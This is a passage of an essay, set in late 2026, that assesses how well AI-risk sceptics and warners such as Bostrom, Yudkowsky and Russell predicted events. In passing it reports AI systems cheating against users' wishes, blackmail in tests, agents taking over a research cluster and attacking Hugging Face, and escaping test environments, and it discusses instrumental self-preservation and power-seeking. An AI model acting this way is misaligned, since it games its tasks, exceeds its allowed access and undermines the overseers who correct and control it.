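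The calculator analogy was right for a long time. In 1997, it was correct to argue that Deep Blue was only a bigger calculator and therefore no threat to anyone outside chess. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) makes a similar point, that few people consider superhuman chess or arithmetic an existential risk. The analogy works because a chess program, like a calculator, does nothing except give one kind of answer when somebody asks for it.

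Pinker's comparison between jet planes and eagles is less useful, because the worry about instrumental goals concerns machines that choose their own steps towards a goal, which jets don't do.

People who warn about AI also argue by definition. *Reason* magazine objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, so that any intelligent machine must act on the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. The objection is fair, though it matters less now that companies sell machines that both predict and act.

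### No malice, no harm

Some people argue that AI will not want to take over, and others that it will share our aims. Both groups conclude that AI will do no harm because it will have no bad motive.

Chess is again a case where this worked. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a superintelligent chess computer whose only aim was to play well would still try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because these would help it win. Chess programs now play far better than any human and have done none of these things. Anyone who expected them to be harmless because their only aim was to play chess well was right.

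Knowing a machine's motives is little help in predicting the harm it may do unless we also know what it can do. A chess program is harmless mainly because it can only choose between legal moves. GPT-6 Astra could also use a computer, and when Hoang asked it to show its chess ability, it fetched a chess engine. That hurt nobody, but Astra had the same goal as a chess program and a much wider range of possible actions.

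### The safeguard that exists

Three arguments assume that people who have a safeguard will use it in time. The safeguards are an off switch, a set of tests, and a human partner who can say no.

Stock exchanges have a safeguard like this. If the main US share index falls 7% in a day, the exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes. The index fell that far four times in March 2020, and trading stopped each time. Regulators had chosen the threshold years earlier, so nobody had to notice the fall, work out its cause or persuade a superior to act.

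A safeguard is much more likely to work in time if it takes effect unless someone intervenes. With most AI safeguards so far, the system has instead kept running unless someone acted. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and decided that the test did not need to stop.

### A sudden jump

People who warned that humans would lose control of AI also have a mixed record of predictions, which suggests that these habits were not limited to people who expected humans to stay in control.

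Bostrom expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence quickly. In 2014 Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, ran an online reading group on his book. In *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), she summarises the three speeds he considered. A slow transition would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate transition likely but did not exclude a slow one. His model was

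rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

Suppose the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its ability, and that the first doubling of ability takes a year. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year. If the difficulty halves with each doubling, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and ability grows without limit within two years. But if the difficulty doubles each time, the next doublings take two years, then four. The disagreement about whether ability will jump suddenly is therefore largely about whether intelligence gets easier or harder to improve.

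Grace found the case for a fast transition unconvincing. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. Grace asked why it would not have read most of it already, before reaching human level. She was right, since developers trained language models on much of the internet years before the models could do research mathematics.

No AI matches people at everything yet, so Bostrom's prediction is untested. Progress so far has been very fast, but there has been no overnight jump. Bostrom also described a "crossover", after which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That would make AI responsible for 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40%. The figure is rough and describes a whole company rather than a single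 system, but it is close enough to half that a moderate transition remains quite possible.

Yudkowsky's early predictions were bolder and did worse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists several. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about the same date. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he described a small group in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program that could rewrite itself. He thought the world's output could then plausibly grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in little more than a week.

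AI has not developed the way the basement scenario described. The leading systems of 2026 came from rich companies with enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Garfinkel suggests that Yudkowsky was influenced by the AI of the time, which people mostly wrote by hand. If so, he made much the same mistake as Dreyfus, who also expected the methods of his day to last.

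Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked" and says that a balanced review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky. He thinks people should take the risk from AI very seriously, but should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates of it more than those of other clever people who have studied the subject for years.

### One project far ahead

Bostrom also thought that, even without a fast transition, the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

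In the reading group's next discussion, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants tried to estimate how large a lead that would take. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of the world's output. It would amount to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the total at the time. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take over. In his view, a decisive advantage would require a rapid jump that surprised most of the world.

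Other participants pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. The Spaniards had help from local allies and the diseases they brought, so superior technology only partly explains their victories. But an AI could find allies too, and might not need to be richer than the rest of the world combined.

So far the prediction has failed. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best openly released models are only months behind. The prediction has not been tested for a superintelligence, and the arithmetic has changed since 2014. If a company spent $81 billion in a single year, the amount Anthropic raised in November, it would need to become only about 120 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion.

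### Machines that misread their instructions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky told many stories about machines that take a goal too literally, such as one that turns the world into paper clips. Many readers took these as a forecast that AI would misunderstand what people ask for. That forecast was wrong, because language models understand ordinary requests very well.

Both men worried instead that a superintelligence would understand what people meant and not care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, is careful not to attribute the cruder view to people at MIRI. He asks whether GPT-4's apparent ability to follow directions and stay within moral limits should still have made them more hopeful. Their older writings had stressed how hard it would be to express human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could judge in plain language whether most outcomes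 were acceptable, which is at least a rough way of doing so.

People at MIRI have replied that the main difficulty was always getting a machine to act on human values, not getting it to recognise them. OpenAI's o3 is evidence for this, since it cheated despite recognising that its users did not want it to. The warning partly held, because making a machine follow human values reliably is still hard, though describing them to it proved easier than the stories suggested.

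Omohundro's prediction has fared better, at least in its weak form. Armstrong and colleagues split it into a weak claim, that an AI with an ordinary goal could come to protect itself and seek resources, and a strong claim, that nearly any AI would very probably do so. In 2014 they thought the weak claim almost certainly true, and the blackmail tests and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster support it. They thought the strong claim needed further assumptions, partly because many people do not seek power or try to improve themselves, whatever their goals. The strong claim still needs those assumptions, since most models in most tests behave well.

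### Russell's eighty years

In 2019, Russell guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away, which would put it at roughly 2099. In the passage that Hanson quotes in *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell says he is fairly confident of "some breathing space" because AI needed several more major breakthroughs. But his forecast is hard to refute, because he adds that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only one breakthrough was needed.

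Russell's predicted date is untested, but it looks much too late to most people who follow the field. He was therefore probably about as wrong about the date as many of the sceptics he criticised. His advice to start early holds up better than theirs, because an earlier arrival only strengthens it. Ng's advice to work on something else was good only if Ng's long timescale was right.

### Why expertise helped so little

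Research on AI forecasting suggests why both sides made such large errors. Armstrong and colleagues describe 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, so experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. More than a third of all the predictions, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too distant to be proved wrong for a long time.

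Experts usually judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. A chess player learns within hours whether a plan was good, but someone who predicts superintelligence in 2099 is unlikely to live long enough to find out whether they were right.

Armstrong and colleagues also separate problems that need only hard work from problems that need a new idea. Project managers can estimate the first kind reasonably well. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how to predict when someone would prove it. The example was a good one, since experts' dates for such a proof turned out to be far off.

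People also should not grade their own predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific claims. Two reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 94% (102 of 108) and 86% (127 of 147) correct. He had mostly extrapolated from the steady growth of computing power, and Armstrong and colleagues advise trusting that model more than his personal judgment. Todd's own errors also support this advice.

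All five case studies found that the people making the predictions had been too confident, including both Dreyfus and the optimists he mocked.

### Who chose the arguments

The table at the start of this section cannot show how reliable sceptics are in general, because most of its arguments come from collections made by their opponents. *Human Compatible*, for example, has a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", as Alexander's review points out, and a section with that title is unlikely to include the sceptics' best arguments.

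A critic who chooses which objections to discuss can make them all look unsound, even if most are sound. Yampolskiy lists 35 objections. If 20 were sound and 15 were not, eight drawn at random would all be unsound only about once in 3,700 attempts, but a critic could always pick eight unsound ones. Yampolskiy is also selective about whose opinion counts. He discounts people with no training in AI safety, and also most AI researchers, because building AI is a different skill from making it safe. That leaves mainly people who chose to work on the danger, and few of them think it is imaginary.

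The sceptics' successes are easy to overlook because nobody keeps a list of the alarms they were right to ignore. For example, in 2020 Alexander, who takes the risk from AI very seriously, made fun of warnings that fake videos might set off a nuclear war, and none has.

Selection affects the record of the warnings too. Garfinkel picked Yudkowsky's worst predictions, and a sympathetic writer could pick better ones. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports his complaint that the case for worrying about AI accidents had also received too little scrutiny for the effort people were devoting to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the warnings were strengthened because critics kept proposing easy solutions and every one had a flaw. If experts often produce bad counter-arguments, the next easy one is probably bad too. But the people who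 found the flaws had also issued the warnings.

Vague wording is another problem. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. Such claims have to be made precise before anyone can test them. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's ironic advice to win arguments by stretching your opponent's claims and narrowing your own. Several verdicts in the table would be more favourable with "for now" in the premise instead of "always". Prescott did write "always", but Ng and Etzioni never said that people would be in control for ever.

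Hindsight also makes old mistakes look more foolish than they were, so it is fairer to judge them by what people could have known when they wrote. Some errors were avoidable, because Samuel's checkers results and the count of projects to build general AI were already public. Others were much harder to avoid, since few people in 2018 had good reason to expect a general-purpose model to disprove a famous conjecture eight years later.

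Finally, the sample is small, and the arguments in it are not independent. Pinker alone made versions of five of the eight, so his way of thinking has a large influence on the results.

### "People are still in charge"

Present-day sceptics reply that twelve years after *Superintelligence*, AI is far more capable and humans still run the world. On this view, it hardly matters if some of the sceptics' reasons were poor, because they were right about the outcome and the people who warned of disaster were wrong.

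The reply often comes with a general argument about long chains of reasoning. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, says "all such doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies". If any step fails, the disaster does not happen. Quillette likewise says a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong". If a scenario has six independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

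This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but 26% is still not reassuring. And a failed step weakens an argument only if the argument depends on it. Quillette's outline of Bostrom's case includes a rapid explosion of intelligence and a decisive lead for the first superintelligence, the two expectations with the weakest support so far. Alexander noted in 2020 that Russell's case does not depend on a very fast transition. It requires only that machines become more capable than people and have goals that differ from ours.

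Reason makes the more original point that an AI trying to steer the world would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems, which respond to whatever it does and which nobody, however intelligent, can predict accurately. This is plausible, and it counts against Yudkowsky's scenario of explosive growth within a week. But a machine would not need perfect predictions to take control away from people, just as humans did not need to be able to predict ecosystems to dominate other species.

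The more confidently warners expected humans to have lost control by now, the more continued control supports the sceptics. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a sceptic who was certain that people would still be in charge in 2026 and a warner who thought this 97% likely because superintelligence was decades away. Seeing that people are still in charge should raise the sceptic's chance of being right from 50% to only about 51% (1 ÷ 1.97). If the warner had instead been 90% sure of disaster by 2010, the sceptic's chance should rise to about 91% (1 ÷ 1.1).

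People who give distant dates can still lose the argument before those dates arrive, because their theory also makes predictions about weaker systems. If no AI had ever protected itself unprompted, escaped a test environment or knowingly gone against its users' wishes, that would have counted heavily against Russell.
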